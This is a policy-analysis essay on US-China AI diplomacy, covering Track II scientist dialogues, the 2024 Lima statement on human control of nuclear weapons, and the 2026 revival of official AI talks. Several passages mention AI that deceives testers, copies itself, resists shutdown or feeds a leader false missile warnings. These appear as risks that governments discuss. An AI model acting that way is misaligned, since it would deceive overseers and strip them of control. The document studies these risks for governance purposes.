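The longest-running dialogue on the subject is probably the one between the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy. It began in 2019 and concerns AI in national security. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, write that it helped prepare the ground for the official talks in Geneva in May 2024. They also write for Brookings, so they are partly describing their own side's success. Even after five years of unofficial dialogue, the two governments arrived in Geneva with different kinds of delegation and different aims.

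Some other channels had better access to political leaders. Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, met Xi in Beijing in July 2023. The Economist reported in August 2024 that he had warned Xi about catastrophic risks from AI, and that American technology executives and former officials had since met Chinese counterparts in a series called the Kissinger Dialogues. This doesn't show that Xi acted on the warning.

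The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that three AI companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Canada's Cohere, had also sent people to two confidential meetings in Geneva the previous year with Chinese experts, including some from Tsinghua and other state-backed institutions. The companies' staff knew far more about frontier models than most professors did, but the participants published no joint statement, so outsiders cannot compare their conclusions with later policy.

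Private talks continued in 2026. In March, over twenty Chinese and American experts discussed international AI agreements at a workshop, according to Peking University iGCU's *Exchange Event with the Scholar Delegation from the U.S. Safe AI Forum* (2026). Samm Sacks, an American specialist in Chinese technology, attended several dialogues in Shanghai and Beijing that summer. In KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026), she describes a sense of "shared vulnerability" among participants. But according to the same article, American officials focused on cyber weaknesses and possible loss of control, while Chinese officials focused on the stability of their political system and on making their own hardware.

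### Warnings in public

Scientists from both countries have also addressed the public. In May 2023, Zhang, Bengio, Hinton and hundreds of others signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but the statement included no specific proposals.

The 2025 warnings were more demanding. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, released that September, urged governments to reach an enforceable international agreement by the end of 2026. Its supporters include Russell, Bengio and Zeng Yi, who heads a Beijing institute for AI safety. A month later, scientists from both countries signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely.

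Governments did not reach such an agreement in the following year. In October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries were still asking for an international body to set containment standards and keep a register of serious incidents, according to Report. The article names Hinton and Bengio but no Chinese signatory, so the appeal can't be counted as another joint warning.

Tsinghua I-AIIG's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026) reports that Xue Lan and the MIT professor Max Tegmark gave this warning inside the US Capitol in April 2026, at an event convened by Senator Bernie Sanders. Sanders opposes the Trump administration and does not set its policy, so the event is evidence that an American politician would listen, but not that the administration did.

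### Who briefed whom

The scientists' contact with the Chinese government is easier to trace than their contact with the American one. The day after the Beijing red lines discussion, they presented their statement to senior Chinese officials and company heads. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), an account by the organisers, says that the officials "expressed enthusiasm". It does not name them, and they may have done so only out of politeness to famous visitors. After the Shanghai meeting, the scientists again presented their statement to senior officials, and Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that Hinton also discussed AI safety in private meetings.

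Several Chinese signatories already had ties to the state. Fu Ying had spent years in the foreign ministry, Xue Lan has chaired a national expert committee on AI governance, and Zeng Yi served on the UN's advisory body on AI. Two people from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, signed in Shanghai. These ties gave the scientists a way to reach officials. They also make the signatures less independent, since people in such positions would be unlikely to sign a text their superiors opposed.

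An AI expert outside IDAIS with access to senior leaders has also raised the concern. Zheng Nanning briefed the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, in April 2025. That July, he warned publicly that self-improving AI could lead to loss of control, Concordia AI reports. It isn't publicly known whether he told the Politburo the same thing.

Some of the scientists' work had a lasting result. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces the founding of the China AI Safety and Development Association, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, to years of effort by influential figures in Chinese AI policy, including their attendance at Bletchley and their signing of the 2023 extinction statement. Carnegie is not a detached observer of this network, because its president signed the Venice statement, but the institution whose origins it describes does exist. Carnegie also says that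 domestic priorities shaped the association, so concern about loss of control was not the only reason for it.

The organisers' accounts name no serving US official whom the scientists briefed, and most US signatories were professors or worked for companies and research groups. Sarah Beran, who was the top China official on Biden's National Security Council, gave KPBS a clearer example of unofficial talks feeding into official ones. After China cut off military talks in 2022, US officials used unofficial dialogues to float ideas for resuming them, then took those ideas back into formal negotiations. In that case, the government was using the experts to pursue something it already wanted. Some participants told KPBS that the Trump administration has engaged less with such dialogues than its predecessors did.

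The dialogues may have influenced one company, Zhipu. It signed the Seoul safety commitments two months after Zhipu's Zhang Peng signed the Beijing red lines. But Zhipu may have signed to look trustworthy to foreign customers, and ByteDance did not sign the commitments even though ByteDance's Li Hang had also signed the red lines.

### Were officials already moving?

The official text closest to the scientists' wording came from the Seoul summit in May 2024. Ministers wrote about AI that evades oversight, deceives people and copies itself without permission, in terms similar to those of the Beijing statement two months earlier. Concordia AI, a Beijing organization, says its head, Brian Tse, urged governments at the summit to agree on red lines. Tse later signed the Shanghai statement. Computer Weekly's headline was *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines*, although the ministers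 wrote of "thresholds".

The match is only limited evidence that the Beijing dialogue influenced the ministers. OpenAI had already let outside testers check whether GPT-4 could copy itself before releasing it in March 2023, so the drafters could have taken the idea from American companies. Even if the dialogue did influence the ministers, China did not sign their text.

Xi announced his Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, the day the Ditchley meeting began. Its text already included the principle that AI should always remain under human control, so the IDAIS statements cannot have been the source of that wording, though the scientists may have influenced Chinese officials earlier by other routes.

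Later official language appears to have several sources. In September 2026, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said governments should stop AI from "getting out of control". He was answering a question about warnings from AI experts, and he referred to recent remarks by people in the US AI industry, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). Guo also called AI an asset shared by all humanity. This resembles the phrase "global public good" in the Venice statement, but the scientists used that phrase for AI safety, while Guo was describing AI itself.

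On misuse of AI, the unofficial talks look closer to government policy. Before the May 2026 summit, the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had produced a report on AI risks from non-state actors, and the London signatories had called for joint action against those risks. Bessent then described the planned official talks in similar terms. But the dialogue, the signatories and Bessent may all have been reacting to Mythos. MacCarthy and Schonander consider Anthropic's announcement of Mythos the turning point in the effort to restart official talks.

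Jack Shanahan, a retired US general, makes the strongest claim for the dialogues. He told KPBS that the 2024 leaders' statement on human control of nuclear weapons was possible only because of "years of quiet dialogue" at the Track II level. He took part in such talks, so he was well placed to know but also had a reason to value them. The talks could have made the announcement possible even if, as MacCarthy and Schonander argue, each government already held the policy for its own reasons.

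The scientists' influence is easiest to see in other expert bodies. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) describes an international exchange that Singapore's government hosted in May 2026. Yao, Zhang, Xue, Bengio and Russell all sat on the exchange's steering committee, which gives them an official host and a wider audience. On the scale used for governments, though, an expert exchange counts at most as preparation for talks between officials.

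### The Pugwash comparison

In their Beijing statement, the signatories recalled that scientists and governments had worked together during the Cold War to help avert nuclear catastrophe. The usual example is the Pugwash conferences, named after the Canadian village where 22 scientists from both sides first met in 1957. Noema, whose publisher co-hosted the Venice meeting, credits Pugwash with several arms-control treaties, but the history supports a more limited claim.

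At a Pugwash conference in London in 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed automatic instruments that would record earthquakes and underground nuclear tests. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took up the idea in a letter to President John F. Kennedy that December. But the governments could not agree on how many inspections to allow, and the treaty they signed in 1963 left underground tests legal.

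American scientists also spent years telling Soviet colleagues that defences against missiles would feed the arms race. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected this argument in 1967, but his government signed a treaty limiting such defences in 1972. Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist who wrote a history of these contacts, gives the scientists part of the credit for the Soviet change of mind. Both governments also had other reasons to sign the treaties. By 1963, the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both leaders and the public feared radioactive fallout. Missile defence was also expensive.

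IDAIS has nothing as well documented as Khrushchev's letter. But it is only three years old, and historians needed decades and the opening of archives to trace Pugwash's influence. A lack of public evidence today therefore only weakly suggests that the AI dialogues failed.

A more important difference may be that breaches of the Beijing red lines would be harder to detect than nuclear tests. An underground nuclear explosion shakes the ground, so other countries can often detect it, but a model that copies itself or deceives its testers inside a company's data centre produces no such signal. To check compliance, each country would have to let outsiders examine some of its most valuable computers, or invent a way to prove what happens on them without giving outsiders access.

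## How did Biden and Xi come to agree on human control of nuclear weapons?

In Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They included no means of checking that either country complied, and agreements are easier to reach without inspections. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser at the time, considers the agreement the two countries' first substantive joint statement on the security risks of AI. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), he recalled that it took more than a year to negotiate.

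### The proposal and the Woodside summit

Sullivan had made the idea public in June 2023. According to Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*, he called for a global accord to bar AI from authorising the use of nuclear weapons without a person taking part in the decision. The rest of his plan was largely about deterring nuclear attack. He spoke of "cracks in our post-Cold War nuclear foundation" and wanted to draw China into arms control talks.

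The United States had already tried to get other governments to accept the principle. In February 2023 it proposed a political declaration on military AI with a sentence on human control of nuclear weapons, then removed the sentence before publishing the final version in November. Bonnie Jenkins, a senior State Department official quoted in Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon*, said the link between AI and nuclear weapons needed "much more discussion" and that the United States did not want the sentence to discourage governments from endorsing the rest. She didn't name the governments that had hesitated.

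Expectations were higher for the meeting between Biden and Xi at Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023. The South China Morning Post ran a headline saying the two were set to pledge a ban on AI in the control of nuclear warheads. Joe Wang, a former State Department official, predicted any agreement with China would be "low-hanging fruit". Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) quoted experts who thought nuclear command could be a point of agreement.

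When Biden and Xi met in 2023, an agreement on nuclear command was still at least a year away. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) has one sentence on AI, which says the leaders affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced systems through government talks. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023) confirms that they agreed to hold such talks. The Carnegie Endowment called this a modest result, since neither side explained the talks' form or scope. The leaders set up no formal process on nuclear command, but Sullivan was to keep discussing it with Wang Yi, China's most senior foreign policy official.

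China was reluctant to agree, even though presumably no sane government wants a computer to start a nuclear war. Lawfare offers two explanations. The United States had already adopted the policy on its own, so it was offering China nothing new in return. Chinese officials may also have valued the proposal less because a rival had made it, a tendency psychologists call reactive devaluation. Sullivan adds a third explanation, that Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies and China would have to separate itself from Russia to accept it. As a negotiator, he has an interest in making the agreement look hard won, but the failure to reach one at Woodside supports his account, because an easy agreement would presumably have been ready by then.

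### One meeting in Geneva

The two governments held the AI talks they had promised at Woodside only once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation, which also included officials from the Commerce Department, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024). Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation, which included officials from the science and industry ministries, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

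Neither government listed anyone from its defence ministry or armed forces, so nuclear command was probably not meant to be the main topic. It may still have come up, since Table.Media's *AI dialogue* (2024) reported the day before the meeting that the United States was urging China to join a declaration on AI and nuclear weapons.

Both readouts describe an exchange of views on the risks of AI and on how each country manages them, but they have little else in common. The Americans wrote that they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China). The Chinese readout, published by Geopolitechs in the original and in translation, doesn't mention this complaint. It says the foreign ministry called for the United Nations to lead on global AI governance and sternly protested against US restrictions on China's AI sector. The Associated Press article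 *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) reports both complaints. Neither government mentioned loss of control, nuclear weapons or a date for another meeting.

The Chinese representatives were serious about the protest. China-US Focus reports that they used the talks to try to get the US to reverse its tightening limits on technology transfers, which agrees with Singer's account. The US side had come to discuss safety and did not intend to bargain over chips. Sullivan concedes that the meeting produced no significant results, but says the two sides identified areas of risk that needed more work.

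In late August, Sullivan and Wang Yi met in Beijing and agreed to hold a second round "at an appropriate time", according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024). They set no date, and no second round took place before Biden left office in January 2025. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that the channel did not survive the change of administration mainly because diplomats and White House generalists ran it without institutions that had both technical knowledge of frontier models and authority over them.

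That may explain why nothing remained for Trump's officials to inherit, but it doesn't explain the eight months after Geneva, when Biden was still in office and both sides said they wanted to continue. Their conflicting aims better explain that period. RSIS (2024), a Singapore research school, warned a week after Geneva that nobody could fully separate AI talks from the wider relationship, and cited China's protest over restrictions as evidence. The American election in November gave Beijing another reason to wait.

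### The Lima statement

In July 2024 China suspended nuclear arms-control talks with the United States in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. Yet when Biden and Xi met in Lima later that year, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House readout.

The Chinese foreign ministry published two English accounts on the morning of 17 November, Beijing time. The main readout, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), includes the sentence on nuclear weapons but uses "stressed" instead of "affirmed". A spokesperson gave more detail in *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), published three and a half hours later.

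| What the leaders agreed about AI | US readout | Main Chinese readout | Chinese overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| People should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Countries should cooperate on AI and use it for good | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| They need to address AI's risks and make it safer | Yes | No | Yes |
| They should develop military AI prudently and responsibly | Yes | No | Yes |

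The overview shows that China did not reject the two sentences on risk, although the main Chinese account alone could give that impression. At most, the difference between the two texts suggests that the ministry wanted the more prominent one to emphasise cooperation. The nuclear commitment appears in all three documents in almost identical words, which is very good evidence that both governments accepted it.

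The shared sentence does not mention AI, so readers have to infer the connection from the sentences around it. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024) made the connection explicit, reporting that humans should have control "instead of AI".

A reporter asked Sullivan that day how imminent the threat was. According to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024), he answered that he was not claiming anyone was about to hand control of nuclear weapons to AI and did not believe the risk was imminent. The long-term risk, he said, was that two major nuclear powers with advanced AI could not reach "a meeting of the minds on basically anything in those spaces". He described the statement on human control as a basic principle on which the two countries could build work on both nuclear risk and AI safety.

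Another reporter asked whether China had changed its position. Sullivan would not speak for Beijing, but he said the two sides had not reached this agreement at Woodside and now they had. This is compatible with MacCarthy and Schonander's view that each government already held the policy. China may never have wanted AI to launch its missiles, but it may still have needed a year to decide whether a joint statement with Washington was worth annoying Moscow.

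### From warning to launch

What the Lima sentence requires depends on where "the decision" begins and ends. Nuclear command is a long chain of people and machines, and even a simplified missile alert has six stages. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who credits Track II talks with making the statement possible, notes that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate systems for nuclear command. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) warns that agreement on the launch decision draws attention away from the less understood problem of how AI influences everything leading up to it.

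Early-warning satellites look for the heat of rocket engines, and radars track objects in flight. AI can help distinguish a missile from sunlight, weather or a space launch. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight on clouds for launches and reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the alarm was false. The Lima sentence would allow AI to run the sensors and filter out alarms it classified as false before an officer saw them.

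**Data fusion.** Computers then combine the reports of many sensors into one picture. In June 1980, a faulty chip in an American warning centre caused displays to show incoming Soviet missiles that did not exist. If several AI models are used in sequence, one model's mistake can become the next one's input, and officers may struggle to trace the mistake. The Lima sentence doesn't cover this stage either.

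In threat assessment, a person or an AI system judges whether an attack is under way. Suppose an AI system detects 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one in every 10,000 days without an attack. If the chance of a real attack on a given day is one in a million, only about 1% of its alarms will be real. An officer who knows only that the system detects 99% of attacks could wrongly conclude that about 99% of its alarms are real. These numbers are invented, but false alarms will outnumber real ones whenever attacks are rare enough.

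Commanders present the leader with the assessment and the available responses. If an attack seems to be under way, the leader may have only minutes to choose, and people under such pressure tend to trust machines too much, a tendency known as automation bias. Shanahan is particularly concerned that leaders may not know AI contributed to the information they see. For example, an analyst might use a language model to summarise intelligence for an unrelated report, and the summary might later end up in a nuclear briefing. He wants officials to disclose any such use of AI.

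At the authorisation stage, the president or other leader decides whether to use nuclear weapons. This is the stage the Lima sentence clearly covers. A government that let a computer program give the order would break its commitment.

After a leader orders a launch, communications systems carry the order and crews execute it. The Lima sentence could be read as allowing machines to do everything after a person has decided. It also doesn't settle what happens if a leader decides in advance. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to make retaliation possible even if an attack killed the leadership. Most accounts say it kept a human crew for the final step. If a leader switched on a modern version with no crew during a crisis, the government could claim that a person had made the decision, but critics could reply that a machine had determined when to launch.

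So the two presidents ruled out AI at one stage and left it possible at four others, and it is unclear whether they ruled it out for execution. The Arms Control Association, an American group that publishes Shanahan's article, said after Lima that a human in the loop was necessary but insufficient. An agreement covering the whole chain would have drawbacks too. Better AI in the sensors could have prevented Petrov's false alarm, and Shanahan says AI might make nuclear war less likely by improving early warning, among other ways. In 2025 he found no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its command system or its formal decisions, but he considered indirect use, through neighbouring intelligence and conventional systems, almost certain.

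### Is it a measure against loss of control?

Fear of losing control of AI may have contributed to the agreement because nuclear weapons are the quickest way for anything, human or machine, to kill hundreds of millions of people. If only people can order their use, an AI system that begins to act outside human direction lacks the most dangerous power it could have. Governments can see the value of this precaution without knowing whether or when such systems will arise. Shanahan describes AI agents that take initiative and learn over time as an enormous risk in nuclear operations, because people may become unable to predict or control them. The Biden administration presented the Lima sentence as a step on AI safety as well as on nuclear risk.

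The Lima sentence restrains a government from choosing to give a computer the power to launch nuclear weapons, which is different from losing control of a runaway AI. A computer given that power might follow its instructions perfectly and still start a war because a sensor failed. The sentence does not mention AI that deceives its operators, copies itself or resists shutdown. It would also do little against such an AI, which could feed a president false warnings and leave the decision in human hands. When Sullivan listed the dangers of AI in 2026, he put a powerful AI with aims of its own in a separate sentence from AI that accidentally escalates a military conflict.

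On this view, the Lima agreement belongs to a much older effort to protect crisis stability, in which neither side in a confrontation feels pressure to strike first or in haste. The history of the wording supports this. In 2022, France, Britain and the United States submitted a paper to the United Nations on responsible practices for nuclear-armed states. They promised, "consistent with long-standing policy", to maintain human control over all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. Shanahan notes that the paper doesn't mention AI. The United States repeated the promise in its 2022 review of nuclear policy, pledging to keep a human in the loop in all cases.

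The three allies' promise was also broader than the one Biden and Xi made in Lima, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The allies included actions that inform and execute that decision, so their promise extended to sensors, assessment and advice, at least where these are critical.

The second reading fits the evidence better. A government worried only about a faulty 1980s computer could have agreed to the Lima sentence, which doesn't depend on AI becoming any more capable than that. The measure still protects people against one consequence of losing control of AI, even if Biden and Xi weren't thinking about that danger when they agreed to it.

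### Laws, military summits and votes

Five weeks after the Lima meeting, Biden signed an annual defence act in which Congress stated that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. This covers how a decision is carried out, which the Lima agreement left vague. But it is a statement of policy with no penalty attached, and Congress had been working on the act for months before the presidents met. A stricter 2023 bill by Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu would have banned federal spending on any nuclear launch by an automated system without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it.

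The two governments have acted less consistently in larger groups. Both supported a general call for responsible military AI at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), in The Hague in February 2023, Reuters reported. At the second, in Seoul in September 2024, officials adopted a non-binding plan that called human control and involvement essential for all actions concerning the use of nuclear weapons. The United States supported the plan, but China did not sign it, according to an AFP report in Fortune (2024).

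China declined the Seoul text about two months before Xi accepted the Lima one. A reporter asked Sullivan about this, and he had no explanation. The wording may be the reason, since "all actions" in the Seoul text is much broader than "the decision" in the Lima one. The Seoul text also covered many other military uses of AI, any of which could have been the obstacle. Or China may have preferred to make the promise directly to the United States, as one great power to another, instead of joining a document that American allies had drafted.

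By the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, the United States had also stopped endorsing the summit declarations. Reuters reported that 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed this one and that neither the United States nor China did.

American votes at the United Nations changed in the same way. The United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain* records that in November 2024 a General Assembly committee approved a resolution on military AI by 165 votes to 2, with North Korea and Russia opposed. The United States voted in favour, but a year later it voted against a similar text. Klare's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025) quotes the American delegation's objection that the text could lead to "a global governance regime" with central control over a critical technology.

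On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly also passed a new resolution on AI in nuclear command, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The resolution demanded human control and oversight of all nuclear command and communications systems, and urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies to that effect. The United States voted against it, even though the text took note of the Lima statement, the US agreement with China.

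The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* names the nine opponents. They include the United States, Russia, France and Britain, but not China, the only other permanent member of the Security Council. The summary doesn't name the countries that abstained, so China may have abstained or voted in favour.

A vote against the resolution did not necessarily mean support for letting machines launch missiles. France and Britain voted no, even though the resolution records their long-standing policy of human control. The text went well beyond that policy by demanding oversight of whole command systems and asking for published doctrines, and it began by calling for the total elimination of nuclear weapons. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3*, from the Indian think tank ORF, describes a divide between states with nuclear weapons and states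 without them. China's position is the exception, and it is hard to explain without knowing how China voted.

| Text | United States | China | What people must control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allied paper at the UN, 2022 | Joined | Did not join | Actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions |
| REAIM plan, September 2024 | Supported | Did not sign | All actions concerning nuclear use |
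| Lima statement, November 2024 | Agreed | Agreed | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| UN resolution, December 2025 | Voted against | Did not vote against | Nuclear command, control and communications systems |

The Lima text has the narrowest wording in the table and is the only one that both governments accepted. The UN General Assembly put the subject on its agenda again for the session that opened in September 2026.

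### Did fear of losing control produce the statement?

The United States had adopted the policy of human control by 2022, before the release of ChatGPT that November and the public warnings about uncontrolled AI in 2023, so those warnings cannot have created it. They may have encouraged Sullivan to propose it to China as an AI measure, and the Bletchley summit, two weeks before the Woodside summit, had made AI safety a respectable subject for leaders. China's position changed between September and November 2024, and there is no public sign of new alarm about AI in Beijing during those weeks.

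For the reasons already given, the wording doesn't support the explanation based on fear of losing control of AI either. The next sentence in the US readout, on the potential risks of military AI, could offer better support, but it is too general to identify any one danger.

The United States proposed the statement, partly for a reason that had little to do with AI. China was expanding its nuclear arsenal and had suspended arms-control talks, so any joint statement on nuclear weapons was valuable to Washington as a possible way back into those talks. RSIS cites an estimate that China had about 500 warheads in early 2024, up from 350 in 2021, compared with 3,708 for the United States. It is less clear what China gained. Xi was preparing to deal with Trump, who had threatened new tariffs, and he told Biden in Lima that the two countries should expand their list of areas for cooperation. The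 statement added to that list without limiting anything China was known to be doing. Xi didn't get relief on chips in exchange. MPR News' *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) reports that he criticised American export controls at the same meeting and that Biden defended them.

Sullivan's answer about imminent risk is unusually good evidence of officials' reasons because it made his own achievement sound smaller. An official seeking credit for averting an AI disaster would have been tempted to say it was close. China's foreign ministry published the commitment without explaining it.

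The two countries gave up little. Neither agreed to remove a system, open a command centre to inspection or slow the development of an AI model, and the United States had already renounced what it gave up. If Sullivan is right about Moscow's opposition, China may have strained its relations with Russia by agreeing. That would suggest that Beijing took the statement seriously, but it wouldn't show why.

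The policy seems to have survived the change of administration in Washington, though Sullivan said in Lima that he had received no assurance from Trump's team. In March 2025, General Anthony Cotton, who then commanded US nuclear forces, told a Senate subcommittee that his command would use AI to speed up decisions but that AI would "remain subordinate" to human authority. This was already American military doctrine before Lima and would probably have remained so without it. The joint effort with China went less well at first, because the AI talks lapsed and Washington opposed the UN resolution that cited the statement. The two governments returned to the subject in their November 2026 understanding on military decisions.

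## Why did official AI talks resume in 2026, and what have they produced?

After the Geneva meeting of May 2024, the two governments held no official talks on AI for more than two years. A cybersecurity scare seems to have brought them back in the spring of 2026. By 4 December, they had agreed to hold a dialogue and to open a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. Both governments have confirmed these agreements in writing. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also says that Trump and Xi agreed not to let AI carry out major military action on its own, but his statement is the main public evidence of that agreement.

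### Mythos and the Beijing summit

The scare was over Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model that found previously unknown software flaws in April. Attackers can exploit such flaws before the software's maker fixes them, and much of the same software runs in both countries. Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, reported that banks and other companies were making urgent repairs, and that government officials feared criminals or terrorists would use Mythos to disrupt the financial system. The US Treasury was helping the country's 11 largest banks with the repairs. This may be one reason Bessent took charge of AI talks with China, although he was also leading the trade talks.

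*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that officials quietly explored reviving talks on an emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, which they attributed to alarm over Mythos in both capitals. Someone who had urged Trump's incoming team to continue Biden's dialogue, and had found it uninterested, is quoted as saying, "That's all changed in the past few weeks." The claim about alarm in Beijing is harder to check than the one about Washington because it comes from unnamed officials.

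On 14 May, during the summit, Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol of best practices to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models. He also said it was "of utmost importance" for the United States to stay ahead in AI, and that China wanted to discuss guardrails because of the American lead. He did not think the two countries would be discussing AI if China were ahead.

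The American lead in AI may help explain why Trump was comfortable with the talks, but it can't explain why they resumed when they did, because the United States was also ahead in 2025, when it showed little interest in talking. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thinks Trump's confidence in the lead gives him more room to approve discussions. Bessent also planned to put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into the arrangements and then take them to the rest of the world. Expecting to write the rules would give him a reason to negotiate them whether or not he feared the technology.

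China confirmed the talks five days later. Zhu (2026), in *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*, reports that foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the two countries leading AI powers, and that the presidents had agreed to a dialogue between their governments. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China had treated the Geneva talks rather like its earlier climate talks with the United States, as a way to steady the whole relationship, while Washington had wanted a specialised channel for managing risk. If China still sees AI talks this way, holding them is a result in itself, even if the officials agree on nothing about AI.

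### AI at the trade talks

The first exchange took place in New York on Sunday, 20 September, four days before Trump and Xi met in Washington. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer. The article is almost entirely about trade, and its one sentence on AI gives no details. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry later called this the two countries' first AI dialogue under their trade consultation mechanism, which deals with tariffs and investment. The ministry said follow-up work would also continue under that mechanism.

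In July, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, predicted that the officials would at most settle basic terms, "like what defines a frontier AI model" (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*). If the officials did agree on a definition, neither government has published it.

Putting AI under the trade talks avoided the mismatch between delegations that MacCarthy and Schonander saw in Geneva. In New York, a cabinet secretary met a vice-premier, and each could speak for his president. But the arrangement also makes the AI talks depend on trade relations and on the time of a few busy negotiators. Xinhua named no AI specialist on either side.

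### The Washington texts

When Xi met Trump on 24 September, he proposed that the two countries continue their AI dialogue and "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI". Bessent had a similar aim in May, so there is good evidence that both governments were willing to discuss misuse.

The White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September, and China's State Council published its own text the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the AI passages from both.

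| Subject | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

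The passages are so alike that officials almost certainly negotiated them together, which leaves little doubt that both governments accepted the dialogue and the channel. On the scale used here, this is shared wording that promises a standing channel. Neither passage mentions loss of control, misuse or any other particular danger.

The American and Chinese passages differ mainly in what they call the technology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, the two sides had agreed to refer to AI as "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese passage doesn't support this claim, since it uses "AI" everywhere the American one uses "SI". The disagreement has little practical effect, because the administration uses "super intelligence" so broadly that an "SI incident" could involve any AI system,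 however simple.

The difference between "by" and "in" November is smaller. A meeting in October would have fit the American wording but not the Chinese. Both governments referred to the "next" exchange, so both apparently counted the New York conversation as the first.

The presidents also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts thought its working groups could help stop disputes from escalating. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

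### Preparing for November

In early October, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, published a possible agenda for the November talks. Someone involved in the Chinese negotiations had told Yuyuan Tantian that time had been very short in September and that the governments would take up specific issues in November. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* suggests that the governments should define a "major risk", decide which model behaviours count as serious loss of control, settle how to report incidents in which a model gets out of control or escapes, and let more countries be heard.

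This is probably the clearest reference to loss of control in anything published around the talks. Chinese state media are unlikely to have suggested such an agenda against the government's wishes, but the article is commentary, and it is unclear how much of the list came from negotiators. On 8 October, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* reports that she told the reporter to ask the responsible department, which suggests that her ministry was not in charge.

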